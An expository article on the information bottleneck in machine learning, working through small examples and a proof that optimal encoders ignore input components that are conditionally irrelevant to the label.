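# Does an information-bottleneck representation discard input components that say nothing about the label?

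## Inputs with several parts and the information-bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck is a method from machine learning and statistics for compressing an input X into a representation Z for predicting a label Y. Z is a function of X, possibly a random one, chosen to keep the information in X about Y and as little else about X as possible. For example, Z may be the activations in one layer of a neural network, or a cluster number shared by similar documents.

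Most inputs contain more than the label requires. A photograph of a handwritten digit also shows the paper under it, and a recording of a spoken sentence also picks up the hum of the room. It is natural to expect a bottleneck to discard the paper and the hum, and the literature often describes the method that way. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) wrote in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that an optimal representation would compress X "by dismissing the irrelevant parts which do not contribute to the prediction". A case small enough to compute by hand helps make that expectation precise.

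### A four-bit example

Let X = (S, N) be a picture with two parts. S is the shape, which is a circle or a square with equal probability. N is the background, which is one of eight equally likely patterns. The label Y names the shape, but the annotator mislabels 10% of pictures at random, so Y equals S with probability 0.9. N is independent of the shape and the annotator's errors. S is the signal component, and the question is whether the representation discards N.

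Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity A with possible values a it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

in bits. Two equally likely shapes give H(S) = 1, eight equally likely backgrounds give H(N) = 3, and the sixteen equally likely pictures give H(X) = 4. The label comes out "circle" half the time, so H(Y) = 1. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. A person who sees the shape still faces a 10% chance that the annotator slipped, and so H(Y|S) = h(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

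Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Mutual information is symmetric in A and B and is zero exactly when the two are independent. The first form gives I(S;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The second form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur under independence. Each correctly labelled pair (a circle labelled circle or a square labelled square) has probability 0.45, where independence would give 0.25, and contributes log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.848. Each mislabelled pair has probability 0.05 and contributes log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −2.322. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.531 again. For the background, I(N;Y) = 0.

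Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third thing: I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C). In the example I(N;Y|S) = 0, since a person who knows the shape is no better at guessing the label after a look at the background; the uncertainty stays at 0.469 bits. (I(N;Y) and I(N;Y|S) are both zero here, but in other examples one can be zero without the other.) The chain rule ties these quantities together. It splits the information that a pair carries into the contribution of one member and whatever the other adds to it:

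I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(N;Y|S) = 0.531 + 0.

So the picture holds four bits, and only about half a bit of that concerns the label.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

An encoder p(z|x) turns the picture X into Z without access to the label Y, so Z cannot hold more information about Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A representation is sufficient if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Among sufficient representations, one with the smallest I(Z;X) is minimal. Achille and Soatto (2017) use these definitions for neural networks in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*.

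Copying the whole picture, Z = X, is always sufficient. Keeping only the shape, Z = S, is sufficient too in this example, because I(S;Y) is already 0.531. The two predict equally well: the best guess from either is to name the shape, and that guess is right 90% of the time. What separates them is how much of the input they hold. The chain rule, applied now to the information about the picture, gives

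I(Z;X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;N|S),

which is 1 + 3 = 4 bits for the full copy and 1 + 0 = 1 bit for the shape alone. The term I(Z;N|S) is the part of the total that goes on the background. No sufficient representation gets below one bit here, since it has to tell circles from squares, and so Z = S is minimal. It is not the only minimal one. Writing 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, or the reverse, makes no difference to any of these quantities, and Achille and Soatto point out that any one-to-one recoding of a representation leaves sufficiency and minimality intact.

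Sufficiency and minimality are much older than neural networks. In *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) trace them to Ronald Fisher, who introduced sufficient statistics as functions of a sample that capture all its information about an unknown parameter. For a run of coin tosses, the share of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, which is why Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé later added minimality, the requirement that a sufficient statistic be a function of every other sufficient statistic. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler connected these ideas to information theory. Shamir and colleagues prove that, in the classical setting, the minimal sufficient statistics are exactly those with the least information about the sample among the statistics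 with the most information about the parameter.

The classical notion of sufficiency is limited in two ways, though. Outside the exponential families, such as the normal and the Bernoulli, no sufficient statistic keeps a fixed size as the sample grows. Sufficiency is also all or nothing, so it doesn't allow for a summary that is slightly less predictive but much more compressed.

### The bottleneck objective

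Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) made that trade possible in *The information bottleneck method*. They started from lossy compression, where an engineer must first choose a distortion function, a rule for how much each kind of error matters. Nobody knows the right rule for speech. They proposed using a second variable to define what is relevant. For example, the relevant part of a recording is the words if the second variable is the transcript, or the voice if it is the speaker's identity. The encoder then has to pass the information about the second variable through a limited set of codewords, the "bottleneck" in the name.

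In the form that Achille and Soatto give it, the objective is to choose the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains given Z. It equals the usual cross-entropy training loss of a classifier that makes the best possible use of Z. The second term charges for everything Z retains about the input, whether it helps with the label or not, and the compression weight β ≥ 0 is the price per bit. A few encoders for the four-bit picture, with their scores at two prices:

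| Z | I(Z;X) | H(Y\|Z) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture, X | 4 | 0.469 | 0.869 | 2.469 |
| The shape, S | 1 | 0.469 | 0.569 | 0.969 |
| The shape, flipped at random 5% of the time | 0.714 | 0.584 | 0.656 | 0.941 |
| The background, N | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the lower value of β, the clean copy of the shape does best of these five. At β = 0.5, a slightly corrupted copy does better. The random flips lose 0.115 bits of prediction but save 0.286 bits of storage, which is a net gain because the objective weights a stored bit half as much as a bit of prediction.

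A constant Z, which carries no information about the input, becomes optimal once β is large enough. Shamir and colleagues note that this is true in general for β ≥ 1, because I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(Z;X). In the example, the labels have a 10% error rate, so I(Z;Y) is at most (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64 times I(Z;X), and a constant Z is already optimal from β = 0.64 upwards. Such a Z discards the shape as well as the background.

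At the other end, small positive values of β push towards a representation that is sufficient and minimal. It is exactly sufficient only in the limit as β approaches zero, because at any positive β a tiny amount of noise in Z still improves the objective. That amount quickly becomes negligible as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the best rate of random flips is about one in 43 million.

When β is exactly zero, however, the second term vanishes and every sufficient representation gets the same score of 0.469, including the shape alone and the whole picture. Ordinary training without a compression term corresponds to this case, so any tendency of ordinary networks to drop backgrounds must be caused by something other than the objective.

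Tishby and colleagues minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), which puts β on the label term, whereas the objective above puts it on I(X;Z). Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) and H(Y) is fixed, the two objectives select the same encoders once β is replaced by 1/β, so a large β in one corresponds to a small β in the other. In the 1999 paper, β = 0 sends every input to a single point, and β → ∞ pushes towards ever finer detail. Both conventions are still in use. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) puts β on the label term, while *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) adds β I(X;Z) to a prediction loss, as above.

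### From clustering to deep networks

For about the first fifteen years, researchers mostly applied the method to problems such as grouping words by the topics they indicate. The 1999 paper gives equations that the optimal encoder must satisfy and an algorithm that iterates them, but both need the joint distribution of X and Y, which is not available for photographs. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky linked the method to deep learning by treating each layer of a network as a representation Z with its own I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y). They suggested that a good network should come close to the bottleneck optimum. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured both quantities in small networks on a synthetic task with 4,096 possible inputs. They reported that training first raises I(Z;Y) and then, over a much longer phase, lowers I(Z;X), even though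 the loss has no compression term.

Researchers disagree about how general that second phase is. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks with rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, showed no such phase, and others in which they did show compression when the task mixed relevant with irrelevant information. The results also depend heavily on the estimator used for mutual information. Conklin and colleagues report the two-phase pattern in the pre-training of large language models, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck and that even late layers of such models hold very rich information.

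Another line of work explicitly includes the compression term in the loss. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced the two information terms, which are intractable for images, with bounds that a network can optimise by gradient descent. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, their method had a test error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without it. The effect of β followed the pattern of the small example. Above roughly 0.01, the error rose sharply because Z held less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came at β values between 0.001 and 0.01, where the upper bound on I(Z;X) was 10 to 100 bits. Although this is well over 3.3 bits, the true value may be much lower, so the bound does not show whether those networks kept anything about the images beyond the digit.

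For the four-bit picture, encoding the shape alone scores better than encoding the whole picture by exactly 3β, for every positive β. But this compares only two of infinitely many encoders. Another might keep the shape and one bit of the background, or scramble the two together in a way that scores well. The comparison therefore leaves open whether every representation that minimises the objective discards all three background bits.

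## What it means for a component to be irrelevant, and to be discarded

The background in the four-bit picture is unrelated to the label in every sense, both alone and together with the shape. In most data, a component can be irrelevant in one sense but not another, and papers that say a bottleneck drops "irrelevant" information do not all use the word in the same sense. "Discard" can also mean two things, that N cannot be guessed from Z or that the encoder does not use N, and either can be true without the other.

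### Three kinds of irrelevance

N is marginally irrelevant if I(N;Y) = 0, so seeing N alone doesn't help someone guess the label Y. N is conditionally irrelevant if I(N;Y|S) = 0, so someone who already sees S learns nothing more about Y from N. N is an independent nuisance if it is independent of S and Y taken together, which means I(N;S,Y) = 0.

The chain rule splits that last quantity in two ways:

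I(N;S,Y) = I(N;S) + I(N;Y|S)

I(N;S,Y) = I(N;Y) + I(N;S|Y).

None of these terms can be negative, so the left side is zero only when both terms on the right are zero. A component is therefore an independent nuisance exactly when it is conditionally irrelevant and independent of S (first line), and every independent nuisance is marginally irrelevant (second line).

Independence from S is enough by itself to make a component irrelevant when S fully determines the label. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) contains a short proof. A disturbance K in the image is independent of the underlying state, while the foreground F and the target Y are both functions of that state, so p(k,f,y) = p(k) p(f,y). The argument still holds if the labels contain random errors unrelated to the disturbance, but it would fail if, for example, an annotator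 made more mistakes on busy backgrounds.

A component can be conditionally irrelevant and still predict the label. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, discusses photographs of cows, which mostly stand on green ground, and camels, which mostly stand on brown. People label the photographs by the animal's shape, so the ground is correlated with the label but independent of it given the shape. For example, let S be the animal, cow or camel with equal probability, and let N be the ground, grass or sand. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass, 80% of the camels stand on sand, and the annotator mislabels 10% of photographs at random. The ground then agrees with the label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which gives I(N;Y) = 1 − h(0.26) ≈ 0.173 bits. But I(N;Y|S) = 0, because the annotator looks only at the animal.

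The reverse happens with a staircase lamp controlled by a switch at each end of the stairs. Let the switch positions S and N be independent fair bits, and let Y = S XOR N, so that the lamp is on when the switches differ. Either switch alone gives no information about the lamp, so I(N;Y) = 0. But someone who knows S can work out Y exactly from N, so I(N;Y|S) = 1 bit. N is therefore independent of S and of Y separately, but not of the pair (S, Y).

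Papers differ on which property they use. Kudo calls a factor a "nuisance" if it is independent of the target, and "redundant" if it is independent of the target given another factor. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict how a scene will develop, describes its nuisance in words as "independent of the future target" but in symbols as conditionally irrelevant given the signal. The cows and camels example fits the formula but not the verbal description. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), a nuisance correlates with the label, though spuriously, which is nearly the opposite of Kudo's usage.

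### Two kinds of discarding

Z is statistically independent of N if I(Z;N) = 0. Someone who sees only Z then can't guess N better than chance. The encoder ignores N if I(Z;N|S) = 0, which means that two inputs with the same S and different N produce the same distribution of Z.

The bottleneck objective bears directly on the second of these quantities, which is one of the two parts of its compression term, I(Z;S) + I(Z;N|S). Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, start from the same split for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Ideally, they argue, one would maximise the information Z holds about the expert's action while keeping I(Z;N|S) below a small threshold. The bottleneck cannot do this selectively, since it does not know which part of the input is N, and so it also charges for I(Z;S). (With continuous quantities a deterministic encoder can make these terms infinite.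 Parekh and colleagues avoid this by adding a little Gaussian noise to Z.)

In the lamp example, take Z = Y. Z is sufficient, and it is minimal because any sufficient representation must hold at least the one bit needed to tell whether the lamp is on. Z is also independent of N, because a person who sees only whether the lamp is on cannot tell which way the second switch points. But flipping N while S is held fixed always flips Z, so the encoder depends on N as much as possible, and I(Z;N|S) = 1.

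Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same XOR construction in a causal setting. They ask whether an output would have stayed the same if someone had changed one variable. Such invariance implies independence after adjusting for common causes, but they prove that no set of independences bounds how often the output would change. Their simplest example has one binary input and one binary output. If the output copies the input in half the cases and negates it in the other half, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the input, although changing the input would change it every time. If the output is instead always 0 in half the cases and always 1 in the other half, the data look identical, but changing the input would never change the output.

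In the lamp, the encoder copies N when S = 0 and negates it when S = 1, so Z depends on N given S, although averaging over S hides this dependence. If the encoder instead tossed a private coin and output N XOR coin, the distribution of Z given S would be the same for both values of N, and the encoder would count as ignoring N. This seems right for present purposes, since nobody who doesn't know the coin's result can learn anything about N from Z.

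With the cows and camels, Z = S gives the opposite result. The encoder ignores the ground completely, but anyone who reads "cow" off Z can guess "grass" and be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. That is I(Z;N) = 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.278 bits, and no cleverer encoder can remove it without losing label information. If Z is sufficient, then N has nothing further to tell about Y to someone who has Z. Whatever connects N to the label must run through Z, and the data processing inequality gives

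I(Z;N) ≥ I(N;Y).

The same argument with S held fixed gives I(Z;N|S) ≥ I(N;Y|S). In this example the lower bound is higher than 0.173, because a sufficient Z has to distinguish cows from camels and so contains at least the 0.278 bits of information about the ground that the animal provides.

How the two quantities relate in general follows from expanding I(N;S,Z) in both orders:

I(Z;N) + I(N;S|Z) = I(N;S) + I(Z;N|S).

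If the encoder ignores N, the last term is zero and I(Z;N) is at most I(N;S), so Z contains information about N only through S. If N is also independent of S, then Z is independent of N. For components that are independent of S, ignoring N therefore implies that Z is independent of N, and the lamp example shows that the converse fails.

Marginal irrelevance does not guarantee even I(Z;N) = 0. Suppose each picture in the shape example also has a stamp in the corner, N, that names one of two annotators. The careful annotator always labels the shape correctly, and the careless one tosses a coin. The stamp is a fair bit, independent of the shape. Both annotators write "circle" half the time, so I(N;Y) = 0. But a sufficient representation has to preserve the probability that the label is "circle", which is 1 or 0 under the careful annotator and ½ under the careless one. The smallest such Z therefore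 has three values (surely circle, surely square, could be either), and each value identifies the annotator.

The table gives the four cases in bits, each with a minimal sufficient representation.

| Component N | I(N;Y) | I(N;Y\|S) | Z | I(Z;N) | I(Z;N\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random background behind a shape | 0 | 0 | The shape | 0 | 0 |
| Second switch of the lamp | 0 | 1 | The lamp | 0 | 1 |
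| Annotator's stamp | 0 | 0.311 | The label probability | 1 | 1 |
| Grass or sand | 0.173 | 0 | The animal | 0.278 | 0 |

N is marginally irrelevant in the first three rows, but what happens to it differs in each. The encoder ignores N in exactly the two rows where N is conditionally irrelevant.

However, I(Z;N|S) can miss an encoder's dependence on N because it compares only combinations of S and N that occur. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the ground would never vary for a given animal, and I(Z;N|S) would be zero for every encoder, including one that used only the ground. Parekh and colleagues define a stricter ideal, f(S,N) = f(S,N′) for all admissible values of N and N′, which can include combinations absent from the training data. The difference matters for shortcuts, which are components that predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere.

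### What to hold fixed

Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as any random variable N that affects the input and satisfies I(Y;N) = 0. The random background, the second switch and the stamp are nuisances by this definition, but the ground under the cows is not. They call a representation Z invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0, and "maximally insensitive" to N if I(Z;N) is only the smallest among sufficient representations. Their theorem linking minimality to invariance uses these definitions.

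In a question-and-answer appendix, Achille and Soatto argue that it is too weak to define a nuisance N by I(Y;N|X) = 0, meaning that N adds no information about the label once the input is known. In many datasets the input determines the label, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the condition holds for every N, which would make everything a nuisance, even the label.

When N is part of X, as it is here, the condition always holds, even with noisy labels, because N adds no information once X is known. In the four-bit picture, the shape meets the condition, just as the background does.

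Conditioning on S avoids this, because fixing S leaves N free to vary. In the lamp example, I(Y;N|X) = 0, since the two switches together determine the lamp, while I(Y;N|S) = 1. Achille and Soatto's objection to conditioning on X therefore does not apply to conditioning on S, provided that S is only part of the input.

Whether N is conditionally irrelevant still depends on how the input is divided into S and N. If S includes a copy of N, then N is automatically conditionally irrelevant. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) build a method on a similar case in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. They take two photographs, V₁ and V₂, of one object from different angles and call V₁ redundant with respect to V₂ if I(Y;V₁|V₂) = 0. When each photograph is enough to identify the object, each is redundant given the other, so whichever one is treated as S, the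 other is conditionally irrelevant even though it is informative about the label.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) define nuisances by the available annotations. They study networks whose internal components are each supposed to predict one human-chosen concept, and they call everything else in the input a nuisance. Some nuisances help to predict the label together with the concepts, and others are independent of the label. They measure how much nuisance information enters the representation with I(N;Z|C), which is I(Z;N|S) with the concepts C in place of S. But the concepts need not be sufficient for the label, so removing every nuisance in their sense can reduce accuracy, as they acknowledge, whereas removing a conditionally irrelevant component cannot.

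We can also hold the label itself fixed. Federici and colleagues split the stored information as I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z) and call the first term superfluous. Superfluous information is not the same as information about N. In the four-bit picture with Z = S, the superfluous part is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, and none of it concerns the background. Someone who knows the label still learns from Z whether the annotator slipped.

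*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) takes a related approach for inputs made from a signal S and a nuisance N, where S determines the label. It groups inputs by a condition C computed from the label, and proves that I(Z;N|C) ≤ I(Z;X|C). Reducing I(Z;X|C) therefore limits how much nuisance information Z can carry given C. But I(Z;X|C) also counts any differences in signal among inputs that share a condition, and the paper cautions against reading it as the amount of nuisance information in general. Conditioning on the label also wouldn't help with the lamp, which lies outside the paper's assumptions, because with Z = Y, I(Z;N|Y) = 0 even though the second switch controls Z.

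### Strong and weak relevance

Researchers met the same difficulties in the 1990s in feature selection, the problem of choosing which input variables to give a learning algorithm. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tested four existing definitions of relevance on one example, and each gave an unexpected result. Kohavi and John (1997) extended the argument in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*.

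Their example is essentially the lamp with extra variables, with five binary features in all. X₁ and X₂ are the switches, and the lamp is Y = X₁ XOR X₂. X₃ is an unrelated bit, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. Intuitively, X₁ is indispensable, one of X₂ and X₄ is needed but not both, and X₃ and X₅ are useless. Under the marginal definition, however, no feature is relevant, because none predicts the lamp alone. Under the definition based on what a feature adds to all the others, only X₁ is relevant, because X₂ and X₄ can replace each other. Deleting every feature that fails this second test would remove both X₂ and X₄ and leave no way to predict the lamp.

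Kohavi and John concluded that relevance needs two degrees. Their scheme can be stated in terms of mutual information, as *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) does. A feature is strongly relevant if it has positive conditional information about the label given all the other features. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but has positive information about the label given some subset of the others, possibly the empty one. It is irrelevant if that information is zero for every subset. In the example, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

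Checking every subset quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, which is one of the criticisms in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021). But when the input has only two parts, N and S, the only subsets to check for N are the empty set and S. N is strongly relevant if I(N;Y|S) > 0, like the second switch and the annotator's stamp. It is weakly relevant if I(N;Y|S) = 0 but I(N;Y) > 0, like the grass and sand. It is irrelevant if both quantities are zero.

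A component that is irrelevant in this sense need not be an independent nuisance. Let N be X₅ and let S be the other four features. N carries no information about the lamp, alone or given S, but X₃, which is part of S, determines N completely. A representation that copied S would therefore reveal N, but one that kept only the state of the lamp would not.

A feature selector keeps or deletes whole variables, so it must keep both switches to predict the lamp, which takes two bits. A learned encoder can combine the switches and store one bit. Kohavi and John also stress that relevance is a property of the distribution and may not match what helps a particular algorithm. In their example, a simple linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero can need a feature that always equals one. That feature is irrelevant by every definition because a constant carries no information.

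### The reading that the claim needs

Read literally, "N says nothing about the label" means I(N;Y) = 0, and the claim that the bottleneck discards every such N is false. Every sufficient representation reveals the annotator's stamp, and flipping the second switch always changes the most compressed description of the lamp.

The claim requires N to be conditionally irrelevant given S, meaning I(N;Y|S) = 0. Then I(X;Y) = I(S;Y), so S is sufficient and an encoder can ignore N without predicting Y any less well. If I(N;Y|S) is positive, the output of every sufficient encoder must carry at least that many bits of information about N given S.

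Conditional irrelevance is not enough to ensure that Z contains no information about N, because Z may carry that information through S. Independence between N and S rules this out, and the two conditions together make N an independent nuisance. Randomly chosen backgrounds placed behind digits meet both conditions by construction, but the fields behind cows do not.

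## Why the exact optimum drops an irrelevant component

If N is conditionally irrelevant given S, using N makes an encoder strictly worse under the bottleneck objective. The proof pairs each encoder that uses N with a version that doesn't receive N, which predicts the label equally well and stores less information about the input.

### The premises

The claim is that every encoder that minimises H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) has I(Z;N|S) = 0. It has six premises.

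1. N is conditionally irrelevant, so p(y|s,n) = p(y|s) for every combination of s and n that occurs. N may still be correlated with S.
2. Both terms of the objective refer to the true joint distribution of X and Y, rather than to an estimate from samples.
3. I(Z;X) is finite.
4. β is greater than zero.
5. The encoder can be any conditional distribution p(z|x), including a random one.
6. Z is a global optimum, meaning that no encoder has a lower score.

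The second premise is unusual in machine learning. Shamir and colleagues name this explicit reliance on the joint distribution as a main difference between the bottleneck and standard learning models. The third premise holds at an optimum if H(Y) is finite. The objective equals H(Y) for a constant Z, so it is at most H(Y) for the best encoder, whose I(Z;X) is therefore at most H(Y)/β.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer could choose only between copying the whole four-bit picture and sending a constant. At β = 0.1 the copy scores 0.869 and the constant scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the engineer would choose the copy, which keeps all three bits of background.

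### The averaging argument

Take any encoder p(z|s,n). Build a second encoder that looks only at S, draws a substitute value n′ at random from p(n|s), and hands the pair (s,n′) to the first encoder. The output of the second encoder has the distribution

q(z|s) = Σₙ p(n|s) p(z|s,n),

which is the average of the original encoder over the values of N that go with s. It ignores N by construction.

The second encoder predicts the label exactly as well as the first. To see this, fix s and write down how often each label occurs together with each code under the original encoder:

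p(y,z|s) = Σₙ p(n|s) p(y|s,n) p(z|s,n)

= p(y|s) Σₙ p(n|s) p(z|s,n)

= p(y|s) q(z|s).

The first line holds because the encoder has no access to the label. The second line uses conditional irrelevance to replace p(y|s,n) with p(y|s) and moves it outside the sum. The last line is the joint distribution of label and code under the second encoder. S, Y and Z therefore have the same joint distribution under both encoders, so H(Y|Z) is also the same.

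Averaging does change the amount stored, which by the chain rule is I(Z;X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;N|S). It preserves the joint distribution of S and Z, so I(Z;S) stays the same, while I(Z;N|S) drops to zero. This lowers I(Z;X) by I(Z;N|S) and the score by β I(Z;N|S), so an encoder with I(Z;N|S) > 0 is not optimal at any positive β. If N is also independent of S, an optimal Z is independent of N.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, published the same argument in a more general form. In place of S it uses any function of the input that leaves the rest of the input conditionally irrelevant, and it covers continuous as well as finite inputs. Armstrong proves that compressing the whole input and compressing only that function give the same best trade-off between storage and prediction. Every optimal encoder of the whole input is also an optimal encoder of the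 function alone. (With continuous quantities an optimum need not exist, as Armstrong notes, and then the statement about optimal encoders is empty.)

The closest earlier statement Armstrong found is a brief passage by Harremoës and Tishby in *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure* (2007). They considered an input with two parts, one of them conditionally irrelevant, and sketched why dropping that part leaves the trade-off unchanged. Their setting was finite, and they did not discuss which encoders are optimal. Armstrong reports that later work on the bottleneck does not seem to have followed up on the observation.

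### What averaging does to particular encoders

Let Z be a full copy of the four-bit picture. The averaged encoder sends the true shape with a random background that is independent of the one in the picture. Its score is the same as the score for sending the shape alone, which is 3β lower than the full copy's. Armstrong analyzes an almost identical example with d bits of background and finds that copying them wastes exactly d bits.

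An encoder can also mix the shape and the background, for example by outputting the correct shape for seven of the eight backgrounds and the wrong shape for the eighth. This Z carries one bit about the picture, of which I(Z;S) = 1 − h(1/8) ≈ 0.456 bits are about the shape and I(Z;N|S) ≈ 0.544 bits are about the background given the shape. The averaged version outputs the wrong shape one time in eight whatever the background is. Both versions match the label 80% of the time, but the averaged version's compression penalty is 0.544β smaller.

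The argument also applies when N and S are correlated. In the cow and camel example, let Z be the ground, which matches the label 74% of the time and takes one bit to store. The averaged encoder takes the animal as input and randomly outputs "grass" for 80% of cows and 20% of camels. Its output also matches the label 74% of the time but stores only 0.278 bits. So under these premises, an encoder that relies on the ground is never optimal, even though the ground predicts the label.

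If Z encodes whether the lamp is on, however, averaging over the second switch makes Z random and raises H(Y|Z) from 0 to 1 bit. The proof fails here at its second line, because p(y|s,n) depends on n.

The proof doesn't depend much on how the objective measures prediction. Averaging preserves the joint distribution of Y and Z, so any measure computed from that distribution stays the same. Tang and Han (2026), in *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck*, replace I(Z;Y) with the Chernoff information, which determines how fast the error rate falls as someone deciding between two hypotheses gets more separately encoded observations. They find that it is still enough to compress a variable that merges all inputs with the same label probabilities.

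The measure of compression matters more. Armstrong also considers a limit on the number of codewords instead of a penalty per bit. Choosing the codeword with the lowest expected loss for each s then gives an encoder that ignores N and does at least as well as the original, but not necessarily better. With a limit of four codewords, for example, an encoder can keep the shape and one bit of the background and predict exactly as well as one that keeps only the shape. A cap on the number of codewords therefore allows the optimal encoder to drop N but doesn't require it to, whereas a penalty on I(Z;X) does.

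### The equation for the optimal encoder

A second route to the same conclusion goes through the equation that Tishby and colleagues derived for the optimal encoder. With β as the price per stored bit, it is

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)) / β) / c(x),

where c(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), here with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. An input x therefore tends to receive a code z whose label probabilities are close to its own, and the smaller β is, the more strongly the encoder prefers close matches.

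The equation comes from asking when a small change to the encoder stops helping. A slight increase in p(z|x) changes the storage term β I(Z;X) at the rate β p(x) log[p(z|x)/p(z)]. It changes the prediction term at the rate −p(x) Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|z)/p(y)], with the sum over labels y. For a given x, the total must be the same for every z in use, since otherwise moving some probability from one code to another would lower the score. Hence

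β log[p(z|x)/p(z)] = Σ p(y|x) log p(y|z) + (a term that depends only on x).

Subtracting Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), which also depends only on x, turns the sum into −KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)). Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the equation.

The input enters the right-hand side only through its label probabilities p(y|x). If N is conditionally irrelevant, p(y|s,n) = p(y|s), so two pictures with the same shape and different backgrounds receive the same distribution over codes. This follows without solving the equation, which Tishby and colleagues call a formal solution because p(z) and p(y|z) on the right depend on the encoder on the left.

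The equation can be solved for the four-bit picture. Suppose Z records the shape with a small rate of random flips, and let e be the probability that the label differs from the recorded value. The ratio of correct to flipped values is then ((1 − e)/e)^(0.8/β). At β = 0.1, e is almost exactly 0.1 and the ratio is 9⁸, which gives the flip rate of about one in 43 million. At β = 0.5, the best flip rate is about 5.4%.

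The equation also shows that the optimum discards more than N. The optimal encoder treats any two inputs with the same label probabilities alike, even if they differ in S. If S included both shape and size, and size had no effect on the annotator's labels, the encoder would ignore size too.

*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) describes the optimal encoder as a soft clustering of inputs by their label probabilities. Domb also proves, restating classical results, that a sufficient representation determines the list of label probabilities p(Y|X), so it must store at least the entropy of that list. For the four-bit picture, the list is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), each half the time, so the minimum is one bit. The pictures with an annotator's stamp have three possible lists, and the minimum is 1.5 bits.

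### Local optima

The sixth premise looks demanding because finding a global optimum can be very hard. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, prove that computing the lowest score is NP-hard for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time for all finite distributions. Even a close approximation is infeasible to compute in general.

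The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all linked to each other. It turns the network into a bottleneck problem in which the input is a random link with a direction and the label is one of the link's two endpoints. The best achievable score then shows whether such a group exists.

The four-bit picture is an easy case. Averaging removes the background and leaves a single fair bit whose label is wrong 10% of the time. Bruno and Vaccaro list this problem among the few with an exact solution.

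For the fate of N, however, a local optimum is enough. Take an encoder with I(Z;N|S) > 0 and let its averaged version take over in a random fraction t of cases, without recording which version was used. The joint distribution of S, Y and Z is the same for every t, so only I(Z;N|S) can change. This quantity is convex in the encoder and is zero at t = 1, so it falls to at most (1 − t) times its original value. Even a very small t therefore lowers the score, which means that an encoder that uses N isn't even a local optimum. The difficulty of the global problem affects how well Z captures the label, but not whether it keeps N. (This assumes that the encoder is free to move in the direction of its average. A neural network with a fixed architecture may not be.)

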